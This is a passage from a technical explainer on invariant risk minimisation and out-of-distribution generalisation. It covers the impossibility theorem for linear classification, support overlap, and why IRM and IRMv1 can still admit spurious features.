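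IRM may not help much even when the invariant features carry only part of the label information. In a confounded regression experiment from the same paper, the squared error in the weights with 50 samples was 0.59 for IRM and 1.48 for ERM. With 2,000 samples it was 0.07 for both, because the spurious feature biased ERM very little in that set-up.

The gain on the anti-causal digits also depended on how the experimenters chose the penalty weight. They tuned it on held-out data from the training environments, where colour predicts the label more accurately than shape. Tuning on such data favours a weak penalty, but all four candidate weights were 10,000 or more, so a weak penalty could not be selected. When Ahuja and colleagues tuned IRM on training data, its test accuracy was only about 16%, possibly because their range of weights began at 0.1.

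The two papers also give different impressions of covariate shift. Ahuja and colleagues cite the earlier work as showing that IRM fails on the covariate-shift digits, but in the earlier experiment both IRM and ERM ended with errors below 10%. Both did badly in the ten-class version, with accuracies of about 60%. One likely reason is that the ten-class version has fewer counterexamples. The colour contradicts the label in at most 5% of its training images, all in the second environment, compared with 15% on average in the two-class version. ERM therefore does not necessarily fail when the invariant features are fully informative, but there is no longer a reason to expect IRM to do better.

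### Which kind are human-labelled data?

Ahuja and colleagues claim that most human-labelled datasets have fully informative invariant features, because annotators look at the digit or the animal and ignore its colour or background. The dialogue in the original IRM paper supports this by noting that several people often label the same image, which brings the label close to a deterministic function of the image.

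The same dialogue attributes an opposing view to Bernhard Schölkopf, who regards digit recognition as anti-causal because the writer's intended digit produced the pixels. The two views concern different labels. In the first, the label is what an annotator reads from the pixels, while in Schölkopf's it is what the writer meant, so a carelessly drawn 7 that looks like a 1 is still a 7. Any other trace of the writer's intention, such as a separate ink colour for each digit, would then carry information about the label that the shape lacks.

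Medical images are a more practical exception. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of an X-ray labelled with the result of a tumour biopsy on the same patient. Nobody chose that label by looking at the image, so there is no reason to assume that the tumour's visible shape contains all the information the image holds about the label.

Human annotators may also rely on the background when an object is blurred. Ahuja and colleagues count such data as partially informative, though they consider the case rare. If every annotator calls a blurred animal on grass a cow, the relation between the whole image and the label is the same everywhere, but shape alone no longer carries all the information about the label. Whether a classifier should use the background depends on whether it is meant to reproduce the annotators' labels or to recognise cows.

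If the claim about human labels is right, it helps explain a disappointing result for IRM. In a benchmark comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, carefully tuned ERM did as well as the specialised methods. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues suggest that many of the datasets were close to covariate shift because people had labelled the images. Alternatively, they suggest, environments such as photographs and sketches of birds may have too little in common for IRM to compare them.

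Researchers often assume which kind of dataset they have. Ahuja and colleagues class the camera-trap pictures and a set of everyday objects on coloured backgrounds as fully informative because they assume the annotators did not need the background. *Invariant Learning via Probability of Sufficient and Necessary Causes* (2023) likewise bases its method on the conditional independence that defines fully informative features, although one passage mistakenly calls this the partially informative case.

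### Can the data show which case holds?

Ahuja and colleagues write that for real data "we do not know if the invariant features are fully or partially informative", but training data can provide evidence. With two classes, if the invariant features are fully informative, the probability of the label given the whole input is the same in every environment where that input can occur. In the anti-causal digits, this probability for a digit between 5 and 9 with a clashing colour is 0.25 in one training environment and 0.43 in the other. Given enough data, this difference shows that the invariant features are not fully informative.

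An engineer who knew the invariant features could also test whether they carry all the label information by checking whether a classifier improves when given the rest of the input. This is easy for coloured digits, because one can remove the colour. In the anti-causal training environments, a classifier given only shape reaches at most 75% accuracy, while one also given colour can reach 80% and 90%. The test is harder for photographs, because separating shape from background is the problem IRM was supposed to solve.

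Comparing probabilities is also harder for photographs, since the same picture rarely occurs in two environments. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues suggest training a separate ERM model in each environment. If the environments' invariant features overlap heavily and the models disagree a lot, this would strongly indicate that the models use spurious features. It would not show that the invariant features are only partially informative. In the first environment of the ten-class digits, for example, no digit has the wrong colour, so a network trained there may learn the colours. It may then disagree with a network trained on the second environment, even though shape is fully informative in both.

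Agreement between training environments is not conclusive either. If the colour flips in the anti-causal dataset had a 10% probability in both training environments, the data would look like covariate shift until the test environment reversed the colours. Full informativeness is defined over all permitted environments, so training data can refute it but cannot establish it without further assumptions about unseen environments.

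## When can no algorithm guarantee generalisation in linear classification?

In linear classification, no algorithm can guarantee out-of-distribution generalisation if the training data leave a gap between the two classes and the test data may fall into it. Ahuja and colleagues proved this for every deterministic algorithm, including ERM and IRM. The result holds with unlimited data and any number of training environments, even if the learner knows which features are invariant.

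### The model and the theorem

The theorem uses the classification model from the previous section, with fully informative invariant features and flip probability $q$. The weights $w^*_{inv}$ define a hyperplane through the origin (a line if there are two invariant features), and the clean label is 1 on one side and 0 on the other. The weight vector has length 1, since rescaling it would not change any label. The hyperplane and $q$ are the same in all environments, but the features may have any distribution.

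The theorem places two conditions on the invariant features in the training environments:

- They are bounded, meaning that their values do not exceed some finite size.
- They are strictly separable. The smallest distance between a training value and the true hyperplane, called the margin, is greater than zero.

Ahuja and colleagues conclude that, under these conditions, every deterministic algorithm returns a classifier whose error exceeds $q$ in some permitted environment. Taken literally, this claim is slightly too strong, because an algorithm might return the true hyperplane by luck. Their proof shows that infinitely many hyperplanes could have produced the same training data, and that an algorithm can succeed for at most one of them.

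### The proof

The lowest possible worst-case error is $q$, which the true labelling rule achieves. If a classifier disagrees with this rule at even one input, then in some permitted environment that input occurs with probability 1. The classifier is right there only when noise flips the label, so its error is $1 - q$, which is greater than $q$. An algorithm therefore succeeds only if its classifier agrees with the true rule at every possible input.

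The training data do not contain enough information to guarantee generalisation. Let $c$ be the margin, $B$ an upper limit on the length of the training vectors, and $w^*_{inv}$ the weights of the true hyperplane. Adding a small vector $\gamma$ that is not parallel to $w^*_{inv}$ tilts the hyperplane. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this changes $w^*_{inv} \cdot z$ by at most $\|\gamma\| B$ at any training point $z$. If $\|\gamma\|$ is at most $c/(2B)$, the change is at most $c/2$. Since $w^*_{inv} \cdot z$ is at least $c$ away from zero, its sign stays the same, so the tilted hyperplane gives every training point the same clean label as the true one. With at least two invariant features, there are infinitely many such tilts.

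If two of these hyperplanes have weight vectors $w$ and $w'$ that point in different directions, they disagree at some point $z$, where $w \cdot z = 1$ and $w' \cdot z = -1$. The training data would be the same whether $w$ or $w'$ defined the true hyperplane, so a deterministic algorithm would return the same classifier in both cases. That classifier cannot agree with both hyperplanes everywhere.

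Choosing a tilt at random does not solve the problem, because the possible tilts form a continuum and a random choice can give positive probability to only countably many of them.

### An example with two features

Let the true weights be (1, 0), so the clean label depends only on the sign of the first feature. The training points $(1, t)$ and $(-1, t)$, for all $t$ between $-1$ and 1, form two vertical line segments with a gap between them. The table compares the true hyperplane with the hyperplane (1, 0.5), whose weights are left unscaled for simplicity. A positive value means label 1.

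| Point | Value for (1, 0) | Value for (1, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| $(1, t)$, training | 1 | between 0.5 and 1.5 |
| $(-1, t)$, training | $-1$ | between $-1.5$ and $-0.5$ |
| $(0.4, -1)$, test | 0.4 | $-0.1$ |

The two hyperplanes agree on all training points but disagree at $(0.4, -1)$. In a test environment concentrated at that point, whichever hyperplane is wrong has error $1 - q$, which is 75% if noise flips a quarter of the labels and 100% if the labels are clean.

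Choosing the hyperplane that stays as far as possible from both classes, as a support vector machine does, does not guarantee generalisation. This method gives (1, 0), the right answer here. But if the true hyperplane were (1, 0.5), the same training data would still give (1, 0), which would misclassify the point $(0.4, -1)$.

Ahuja and colleagues assume that every invariant feature has a non-zero weight, since a feature with zero weight could count as spurious. Rotating the whole example by 45 degrees makes it satisfy this assumption. The true weights become about (0.71, 0.71), and all distances and labels stay the same.

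Each coordinate of the test point lies within its training range, but the combination is new. The theorem therefore rules out guarantees even for some points that lie between the training examples.

The example also shows why the theorem needs both conditions. Every hyperplane $(1, b)$ with $b$ between $-1$ and $1$ fits the training data. If the data also included $(0.4, -1)$ with clean label 1, $b$ could be at most 0.4. Points even closer to the true line would narrow the range further, and with no gap, only $b = 0$ might remain. Unbounded features would also narrow the range. If $t$ could take any value, $(1, 0.5)$ would misclassify the training point $(1, -3)$, and every other non-zero $b$ would misclassify some point too.

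More environments help only if they add new feature values. A thousand environments that distribute their data differently over the same two segments leave the same range for $b$. In linear regression, by contrast, differences in distribution alone are enough to identify the correct weights.

### Partially informative features and regression

The theorem also holds when the invariant features are only partially informative, so the noise may depend on the spurious features. The true rule still has the lowest worst-case error. The tilting argument uses only the bound and the gap, neither of which involves the spurious features. The environment in which the wrong classifier fails also still works, because it is concentrated at a single point, where the spurious features are constant and cannot help predict the noise.

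Ahuja and colleagues also extend the result to features with continuous distributions by replacing the test point with a small ball around it. The argument still works for more than two classes if gaps separate adjacent classes, and for a mixing matrix $S$ from which one can recover only the invariant features.

Regression avoids this problem because its numerical labels determine the size of each weight. If the label in the example were $w^*_{inv} \cdot z$ plus noise with mean zero, the expected label at $(1, 1)$ would be 1 for the weights (1, 0) and 1.5 for (1, 0.5), so a learner with enough training data could distinguish the two.

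For a similar reason, the theorem depends on the flip probability being constant. In logistic regression, the probability of label 1 rises gradually with $w^*_{inv} \cdot z$. At $(1, 1)$ it would be 73% for the weights (1, 0) and 82% for (1, 0.5), so a learner that knew the labels followed this model could use their frequencies to tell the two hyperplanes apart. Human labels might provide some of this information if annotators disagree more often about borderline pictures, but they provide none if the annotators always agree.

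### Three kinds of support overlap

One way to make the problem solvable is to restrict where the test features may fall. Ahuja and colleagues do this by assuming support overlap for the invariant features, for the spurious features, or for both jointly. Joint support overlap means that every combination of invariant and spurious values was possible in some training environment. With $\mathcal{Z}^e_{inv}$ for the support of the invariant features in environment $e$, the condition on the invariant features is

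$$\mathcal{Z}^e_{inv} \subseteq \bigcup_{e' \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} \mathcal{Z}^{e'}_{inv} \quad \text{for all } e \in \mathcal{E}_{all}.$$

Joint overlap implies overlap for each group separately, but the reverse does not hold. If every training cow stands on grass and every training camel on sand, a cow on sand combines a shape and a background that both occur in training, but never together. Spurious overlap can also fail on its own, as in the dataset of everyday objects on coloured backgrounds, where the test backgrounds have colours that never occur in training.

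The counterexample no longer works if the invariant features overlap between training and test. In the two-feature example, all test points then lie on the two training segments, where the classifiers (1, 0) and (1, 0.5) give the same labels. Both have error $q$ in every permitted environment, so an algorithm can succeed without finding the true hyperplane. ERM and IRM can still fail if the spurious features take new values. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) cites the theorem as a reason to assume overlap for causal features, and notes that the distribution of these features may still change.

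Changes in distribution matter when data are limited. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) takes the lowest ratio of training to test probability among all events with at least some minimum probability at test. Its bound on the number of samples grows roughly in inverse proportion to this ratio. If the test pictures all show a pose that makes up 1% of the training pictures, the ratio is at most 0.01, and the bound requires at least about a hundred times as many samples as it would without the shift. If the pose never occurs in training, the ratio is zero and the bound gives no guarantee.

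### Does the worst case ask for too much?

Ahuja and colleagues call overlap of the invariant features necessary, but their theorem shows this only when the test features may take any value. An engineer may care about fewer environments, so *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Deng and Jia, 2022) defines success relative to a chosen set of test environments $\mathcal{E}_{ood}$, which may be smaller than $\mathcal{E}_{all}$.

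They then replace overlap with a weaker condition. Let $F(P)$ be the set of linear classifiers that have the lowest error on a distribution $P$ of invariant features and labels. If $P^{tr}$ is the pooled training distribution, the condition is

$$F(P^{tr}) \subseteq F(P^e) \quad \text{for all } e \in \mathcal{E}_{ood}.$$

In words, every linear classifier that is optimal on the pooled training features must also be optimal in each test environment.

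If the classes are separable, support overlap implies this condition. The true hyperplane is optimal in training, and any other optimal classifier must agree with it on the training points. If the test points take only values seen in training, that classifier also agrees with the true hyperplane on the test points, so it is optimal at test too.

The reverse is false. Suppose that the training points are the two segments from before and the test points are $(2, t)$ and $(-2, t)$, again with $t$ between $-1$ and $1$. None of these values occurred in training, so the supports do not overlap. But every line that separates the training segments also labels the test segments correctly, because the test points only lie further from the boundary. A test environment at $(0.4, -1)$ violates the condition, because the classifier with weights $(1, 0.5)$ is optimal in training and wrong there.

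This weaker condition comes close to assuming the desired conclusion. For a learner that already has the invariant features, it requires that any linear classifier that best fits the training data also work at test. Still, it identifies what can go wrong more precisely than support overlap does. New feature values are harmless if all the hyperplanes that fit the training data classify them the same way. Whether they do depends on the unseen test environments, so an engineer cannot check the condition from training data alone. The condition also does not specify how to find the invariant features. Deng and Jia propose their own algorithm for that.

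One could ask for a low average error instead of a low worst-case error. If the test points in the example were spread evenly over the square where both features lie between $-1$ and 1, (1, 0) and (1, 0.5) would disagree on 12.5% of them. With clean labels, none of the hyperplanes $(1, b)$ that fit the training data would have an error above 25%. The theorem rules out a guarantee for every environment, but not a classifier that does reasonably well in many of them.

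### Guarantees since the theorem

Some recent guarantees only appear to contradict the theorem. *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (Zheng, 2026) answers yes for a form of training that penalises complex predictors. However, its guarantee concerns the average risk over the test environments and includes a term for the difference between the training and test distributions. Zheng writes that nothing can be done about this term, because the test data are not available during training.

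The term makes the bound uninformative in the case covered by the impossibility theorem. If the training and test distributions have no values in common, each distance in Zheng's formula reaches its maximum of $\sqrt{\ln 2}$. The term then equals about 2.35 times the largest possible loss, so the bound does not rule out any test risk.

*Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that considering fewer candidate classifiers is not enough by itself to guarantee generalisation. In its setting, the set of inputs is infinite, the labels are clean, and the learner must recover the whole rule from the labels in a finite region. For any class of more than two candidate rules, no size of training region is sufficient for every region of that size. As in the theorem of Ahuja and colleagues, the reason is that no learner can distinguish two rules that agree on everything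 it has seen.

Suppose the only candidates are the hyperplanes $(1, 0)$, $(1, 0.5)$ and $(1, -0.5)$. The two points $(0.4, -1)$ and $(0.4, 1)$ are enough to identify the true one, but a million points on the original segments are not. Yang and colleagues conclude that a guarantee depends on both the class of rules and how the data are divided into training and test regions.

Aaronson and colleagues guarantee generalisation by making an assumption about this division. They consider rules that use only a few features. If the training and test distributions match on every feature that either the true rule or the learned rule uses, the learned rule generalises, however much the other features change. In the two-feature example, the rules (1, 0) and (1, 0.5) together use both features, so the distribution of both would have to match. A test environment at $(0.4, -1)$ violates this.

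Generalisation is not guaranteed if the training and test data match only on the features that determine the label. Aaronson and colleagues give the example of a network that learns to tell cats from dogs on pictures whose top-left pixel is always red. A classifier that answers correctly when the pixel is red and gives the opposite answer when it is yellow makes no errors in training. If the pixel is yellow in the test pictures, the classifier gets every one wrong, even though they show the same kinds of cats and dogs.

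## Why does invariance fail to rule out spurious features?

The impossibility theorem does not apply when every invariant feature value possible at test was also possible in training, but IRM may still return a classifier that uses spurious features. When the invariant features are fully informative, a classifier can give some weight to a spurious feature and still be optimal in every training environment, so it satisfies the IRM constraint exactly.

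### An example with two binary features

Ahuja and colleagues show this with a small example based on work by Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur. The invariant feature $X_{inv}$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label always equals it. The spurious feature $X_{spu}$ copies $X_{inv}$ with probability $p^e$ and otherwise takes the opposite value. Only $p^e$, which is above 1/2, differs between training environments. $X_{inv}$ could represent the animal's shape and $X_{spu}$ the background.

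A linear classifier predicts label 1 when its score is at least zero, where the score is

$$w_{inv}x_{inv} + w_{spu}x_{spu} - \tfrac{1}{2}(w_{inv} + w_{spu}).$$

The table compares a classifier that uses only the shape with one that relies on the background almost as much.

| $x_{inv}$ | $x_{spu}$ | Label | Score for weights (1, 0) | Score for weights (1, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
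| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | $-0.5$ | $-0.05$ |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | $-0.5$ | $-0.95$ |
| 1 | $-1$ (test only) | 1 | 0.5 | $-0.85$ |

Both classifiers label the four training inputs correctly. In general, the score is $(w_{inv} + w_{spu})/2$ at $(1, 1)$ and $(w_{inv} - w_{spu})/2$ at $(1, 0)$, and the scores at $(0, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are their respective negatives. So all four labels are correct whenever $w_{inv} > |w_{spu}|$.

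Every such classifier has zero error in every training environment, so no classifier fitted to a single environment could have lower error there. The representation that keeps both features therefore satisfies the IRM constraint under 0-1 loss. The average training error is also zero, so all these classifiers solve both the IRM and ERM problems.

Adding environments does not help, because changing $p^e$ only changes how often each of the four inputs occurs. A classifier that is right on all four has zero error whether $p^e$ is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.99. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* builds variation in the spurious correlation into its training environments, but that variation is also present in this example and is not enough.

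Training examples whose background contradicts their shape limit how much the classifier can rely on the background. Without them, $p^e$ would be 1 in every training environment, and a classifier with weights (0, 1), which ignores the shape, would also have zero training error. A few such examples rule out this classifier by forcing $w_{spu}$ below $w_{inv}$, but adding more can never force $w_{spu}$ to zero.

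### When does the spurious weight cause errors?

The spurious weight is harmless as long as both features stay in $\{0, 1\}$. Even if every test background contradicts the shape, the classifier with weights (1, 0.9) makes no errors. It fails when the background takes a new value, as in the last row of the table.

How extreme the new value must be depends on the weight. With $w_{inv} = 1$ and a positive spurious weight $b$, the classifier gets an example with $x_{inv} = 1$ wrong when

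$$x_{spu} < \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2b}.$$

This threshold is about $-0.06$ for $b = 0.9$, $-4.5$ for $b = 0.1$ and $-49.5$ for $b = 0.01$. Reducing the weight makes the classifier more robust, but if the background can take any value, only a weight of zero is safe.

Ahuja and colleagues generalise the example to the linear classification model with fully informative features and label noise $q$. They assume that the invariant features are bounded in training, strictly separable, and have support overlap. The spurious features are also bounded in training. Their theorem has two halves:

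- With joint support overlap, ERM and IRM both solve the worst-case problem. Some of their solutions use spurious features and still have the lowest possible worst-case error, $q$.
- Without support overlap for the spurious features, ERM and IRM both fail. No classifier that uses spurious features has a worst-case error of $q$, but such classifiers remain among the solutions of both methods.

Invariance fails in the sense that solving the ERM or IRM problem does not guarantee generalisation. The true labelling rule is also a solution, and an algorithm might return it, but that depends on how the model is trained. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) proves that ordinary training can favour the spurious feature even when the stable one determines the label. Choosing the right solution by design requires a criterion besides invariance, such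 as low entropy.

### The proof of the theorem

The proof adapts the tilting argument behind the impossibility theorem. It adds a vector of weights $\gamma$ on the spurious features to the true labelling rule. Let $c$ be the margin of the invariant features and $B$ an upper limit on the length of the spurious training vectors. If $\|\gamma\|$ is at most $c/(2B)$, the added weights change the score of each training example by at most half the margin, so no training prediction changes. The new classifier therefore has error $q$ in every training environment. No classifier can do better in those environments, so the new classifier solves both the ERM and the IRM problem.

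The first half of the theorem holds because every other solution must also have error $q$ in each training environment. It must then agree with the true rule on the training inputs, except perhaps on a set with probability zero. With joint support overlap, the test inputs come from the same set as the training inputs, so the solution agrees with the true rule on them too.

For the second half, take any input and change a spurious feature that has non-zero weight until the classifier's prediction is wrong. In a test environment concentrated at the changed input, the classifier has error $1 - q$.

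It is not enough for the training and test data to overlap in each group of features separately. If $p^e$ is 1 throughout training and lower at test, a classifier that uses only the background solves both training problems but misclassifies the new combination of $x_{inv} = 1$ with $x_{spu} = 0$.

A single new value of the spurious features is also not enough for the second half, because the proof assumes that they can change arbitrarily. If the only new background in the binary example were 0.5, halfway between the familiar ones, support overlap would be violated, but every classifier with $w_{inv} > |w_{spu}|$ would still be right, because the score would be $w_{inv}/2$ for one shape and $-w_{inv}/2$ for the other, whatever the spurious weight.

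The theorem does not explain every failure on fully informative data. In the ten-class coloured digits, every digit can occur with every colour in training. If the test shapes resemble the training shapes, joint overlap roughly holds, and both methods should succeed with unlimited data. Their low accuracies must then have another cause, such as limited data or the training procedure.

### Why the constraint works better with partially informative features

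In the regression example with two environments, the constraint ruled out using both features together because the spurious feature carried information about the label noise, and this information was more reliable in one environment than in the other.

Ahuja and colleagues give a classification example that contains both kinds of spurious feature. The label is a binary $X_{inv}$, flipped with probability $q$. One spurious feature copies the final label, with a flip probability $u^e$ that varies between environments. The other copies $X_{inv}$, with independent flips.

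The feature that copies the label behaves like the colour in the anti-causal digits. The probability of each label given this feature changes with $u^e$, so no single output minimises cross-entropy in every environment, and the constraint excludes the feature.

IRM can detect a spurious feature when the information it adds about the label changes between environments. The feature that copies $X_{inv}$ adds no information once $X_{inv}$ is known, because the probability of label 1 is then $q$ or $1 - q$ in every environment, whatever the value of the copy. The constraint therefore permits a classifier to use both features, and Ahuja and colleagues prove that IRM fails for this reason.

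The constraint can fail even when the invariant features are only partially informative about the label. For linear classification, *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* proves that, under mild conditions, some predictor uses only non-invariant features, satisfies the constraint, and has a lower training risk than the best invariant predictor. In the non-linear case, the paper constructs a classifier that is extremely close to optimal in training but does worse than chance on sufficiently different test distributions.

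### Why the IRMv1 penalty almost vanishes

The argument so far mostly used 0-1 loss. With logistic loss, IRMv1 has a similar problem, because its penalty can be close to zero for a classifier that relies heavily on the background.

To see this, code both features as $-1$ and 1, so that the score is simply $w_{inv}x_{inv} + w_{spu}x_{spu}$. Let the weights be (10, 5) and $p^e = 0.9$. The score is on the correct side of zero for every example. Its distance from zero is 15 for the 90% of examples whose background agrees with the shape and 5 for the other 10%. The gradient in the penalty is

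$$-0.9 \cdot \frac{15}{1+e^{15}} - 0.1 \cdot \frac{5}{1+e^{5}} \approx -0.003.$$

Its square is only about 0.00001. The next table shows the effect of increasing both weights by the same factor, which leaves every predicted label unchanged.

| Weights | Logistic loss | Gradient | Squared gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 0.075 | $-0.15$ | 0.024 |
| (5, 2.5) | 0.0084 | $-0.023$ | 0.0005 |
| (10, 5) | 0.0007 | $-0.003$ | 0.00001 |
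| (20, 10) | 0.000005 | $-0.00005$ | 0.000000002 |

Raising the penalty weight $\lambda$ does not solve the problem. At $\lambda = 10{,}000$, the penalty for the weights (10, 5) is about 0.11, far larger than the loss. But training can reduce the penalty to about 0.00002 by doubling both weights, which leaves the classifier just as reliant on the background. Arjovsky and colleagues fixed the dummy classifier at 1.0 to prevent such rescaling, but on separable data, enlarging the representation alone still shrinks the penalty.

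IRMv1 still penalises a classifier that uses only the background, because that classifier makes errors. With $p^e = 0.9$, its gradient is zero at a weight of about 2.2. In a second environment with $p^e = 0.8$, the same weight gives a squared gradient of about 0.05, compared with about 0.00004 for the weights (10, 5). A larger weight would not remove this penalty, since logistic loss is high for confident errors. IRMv1 can therefore reject a classifier that uses only the background, but it barely penalises one that combines background with shape.

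Yoshida and Slavakis (2025) prove a general version of this result in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*. If the sum of the training risks is at most $\delta$, the squared gradient in each environment is at most $2L\delta$, where $L$ limits how fast the gradient can change with the multiplier. A predictor with a sufficiently low loss therefore has a small penalty, whichever features it uses. The bound can be loose. For the weights (10, 5) and a single environment with $p^e = 0.9$, it is about 0.07, several thousand times the actual value. As the weights grow, however, the loss falls much faster than $L$ rises, so the bound also tends to zero.

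They warn that the penalty can be small in training and large at test time. In the binary example, a test environment with $x_{inv} = 1$ and $x_{spu} = -3$ gives the weights (10, 5) a score of $-5$ and a squared gradient of about 25. Yoshida and Slavakis attribute the problem to a lack of diversity among training environments. They simulate more extreme environments by reweighting the penalties from the existing ones, and report better results than other IRM variants on four image datasets. This would not solve the binary example, because the gradient tends to zero at each of the four training inputs and reweighting those inputs cannot make it large.

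Partially informative features can cause a similar problem when data are limited. *Malign Overfitting* (Wald, Yona and colleagues, 2022) studies a linear model in which the label determines the mean of each of two input components, one stable and one spurious. The spurious component's strength and direction vary between environments. A linear classifier can fit every training example if the input has many more dimensions than there are examples.

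In some settings, any learning rule that separates the training data with a given margin provably has, with probability at least 99%, a worst-case error of at least 50%. A different algorithm, which does not always separate the training data, can have an error close to zero in the same setting. An invariant classifier that fits the training data exists, but a learner cannot reliably tell it apart from the other classifiers that fit. In simulations, several popular methods for removing spurious features fit the training data perfectly when the model was large enough.

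### Which parts of the argument depend on the loss?

The binary example also shows how the loss function affects the result. The features are still coded as $-1$ and 1, with weight $a$ on the invariant feature and weight $b$ on the spurious one. For an example with label 1, the score is $a + b$ if the background agrees with the shape and $a - b$ if it does not. For the other label, both scores change sign. The table gives the condition these two scores must meet to minimise the training loss when both kinds of example occur.

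| Loss | Condition on $a + b$ and $a - b$ | Best weights $(a, b)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0-1 loss | Both positive | Any with $a > \lvert b\rvert$ |
| Squared loss, clean labels | Both equal to 1 | (1, 0) |
| Logistic loss, clean labels | Both as large as possible | No finite optimum |
| Logistic loss, 25% of labels flipped | Both equal to $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ | (1.10, 0) |

Squared loss gives the equations $a + b = 1$ and $a - b = 1$, whose only solution has $b = 0$, so ERM with squared loss finds the invariant predictor here without the invariance constraint. Under 0-1 loss, $a$ and $b$ only have to satisfy two inequalities. These leave a range of values for $b$, so IRM with 0-1 loss also allows predictors with nonzero $b$.

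However, squared loss is not a general solution for classification. Suppose that the invariant feature takes the values $-3$, $-1$, 1 and 3 equally often, the label is its sign, and the background matches this sign 90% of the time. No linear function of the invariant feature equals the label at every input, and adding the background improves the fit. The best weights are about 0.30 on the invariant feature and 0.33 on the background. This classifier misclassifies 5% of the training examples, although one that ignored the background could get them all right.

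With logistic loss and clean labels, classifiers no longer tie exactly, because different finite weights usually give different losses. But the loss approaches zero as the weights grow along any direction with $a > |b|$, so a classifier with low loss can still give the background a sizeable share of the weight. No perfect classifier satisfies the IRM constraint exactly, because multiplying its output by a number above 1 lowers its loss. Training therefore has to accept approximate solutions, which can still use the background.

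Label noise removes the problem for linear logistic regression in this example. If a quarter of the labels are flipped independently of both features, very confident predictions have a high average loss, and the squared gradient at the weights (10, 5) rises from 0.00001 to about 12. The best weights are then (1.10, 0) in every environment, and both ERM and IRM find them with enough data.

This result depends on the classifier being linear in its log-odds. For their example with label noise, Ahuja and colleagues use a more flexible classifier that outputs a probability of $1 - q$ when a linear score is at least zero and $q$ otherwise. Any linear score with $w_{inv} > |w_{spu}|$ then gives the correct probabilities on all training inputs. The classifier minimises cross-entropy in every environment and satisfies the IRM constraint exactly, but its prediction can change when the background takes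 a new value. A neural network can approximate this step function closely, so neither logistic loss nor label noise is enough to rule out spurious features in flexible models.

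## Could the fault lie in the method rather than in the principle?

When the invariant features are fully informative, even an exact solution of the IRM problem may use the background. In practice, nobody solves that problem exactly. Engineers replace the constraint with a penalty, train on finite samples from a few environments and stop gradient descent after a limited time. Each of these compromises can make a classifier rely on spurious features, so improving IRM's poor results might require a better method rather than another principle.

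### What the linear form of IRM lets through

Full IRM allows any function as the classifier on top of the representation. The practical version allows only linear classifiers, and IRMv1 tests only a single multiplier, which amounts to the same restriction. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues show in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that restricting the classifier to linear functions weakens the constraint, so some predictors satisfy the linear version but not the full one.

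With squared loss, the full constraint requires each output value to equal the average label of the inputs that receive it, in every environment. The linear constraint only requires that multiplying all outputs by the same number would not lower the loss in any environment. A predictor can meet this condition by being too confident on some inputs and too cautious on others.

Their example reduces the coloured digits to two bits, shape and colour, with a label of $-1$ or 1. The shape bit is the label with a 10% chance of being flipped in every environment. For the colour bit, that chance is 20% in the first training environment, 25% in the second and 90% at test. In training, the shape therefore predicts the label better than the colour does, unlike in the original coloured digits.

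Consider predictors of the form $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, with weight $w_1$ on the shape and $w_2$ on the colour. Let $a = 0.8$ be the correlation between shape and label, and $b_e$ the correlation between colour and label, which is 0.6 in the first environment and 0.5 in the second. The gradient in the IRMv1 penalty is zero when

$$w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 2ab_e w_1 w_2 = a w_1 + b_e w_2.$$

Subtracting one environment's equation from the other's gives $2a w_1 w_2 = w_2$. If $w_2 = 0$, the solutions are the shape-only predictor, with $w_1 = 0.8$, and the zero predictor. Otherwise $w_1 = 1/(2a) = 0.625$, and either environment's equation gives $w_2 = \pm 0.33$. Léon Bottou, a co-author of the original IRM paper, contributed this derivation after Kamath and colleagues had found the solutions numerically.

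The table compares the predictors that the three methods choose. The losses are half the mean squared error.

| Method | Weight on shape | Weight on colour | Training losses | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0 | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Linear IRM | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |

Linear IRM relies on the colour more than ERM does and has a higher test loss. When colour and shape both indicate label 1, it predicts 0.96, although the average label is 0.95 in the first environment and 0.93 in the second. When only the shape indicates label 1, it predicts 0.29, although the averages are 0.38 and 0.50. The two kinds of error cancel in the gradient. An unrestricted classifier could correct each output separately, and the corrections would differ between the environments, so full IRM rules out this representation.

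More environments of the same kind do not help. The gradient changes linearly with the colour's flip probability, so a predictor with zero gradient at two flip probabilities has zero gradient at all of them. Linear IRM still selects the wrong predictor as long as the average flip probability in training is below about 29%. A larger penalty weight $\lambda$ makes the result worse, because it moves IRMv1 from the ERM solution towards the linear IRM solution.

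The example is limited, however, because all three predictors assign the label that matches the shape. Their error rate is therefore 10% in every environment, and they differ only in confidence. The extra solutions also exist only when label noise is below 14.6% or above 85.4%, so they do not arise in the original coloured digits, which have 25% noise. With logistic loss, the lower cutoff is about 7.7%.

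With squared loss, the failure also disappears when the labels are clean. The shape is then fully informative, so the shape-only predictor has zero loss and no other solution can beat it. In the example with 10% noise, the shape is only partially informative. This gap between full and linear IRM therefore does not explain why IRM has trouble with clean labels.

Kamath and colleagues also trained neural networks on coloured digits with squared loss, using 100 random settings for each method. On the original problem, IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss than ERM. With the noise levels from the example, the two methods did about equally well, although the theory predicts that IRMv1 does worse. IRMv1's disadvantage was clearer when the network processed shape and colour in separate branches, as the two-bit example does.

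### Penalties that shrink a feature without removing it

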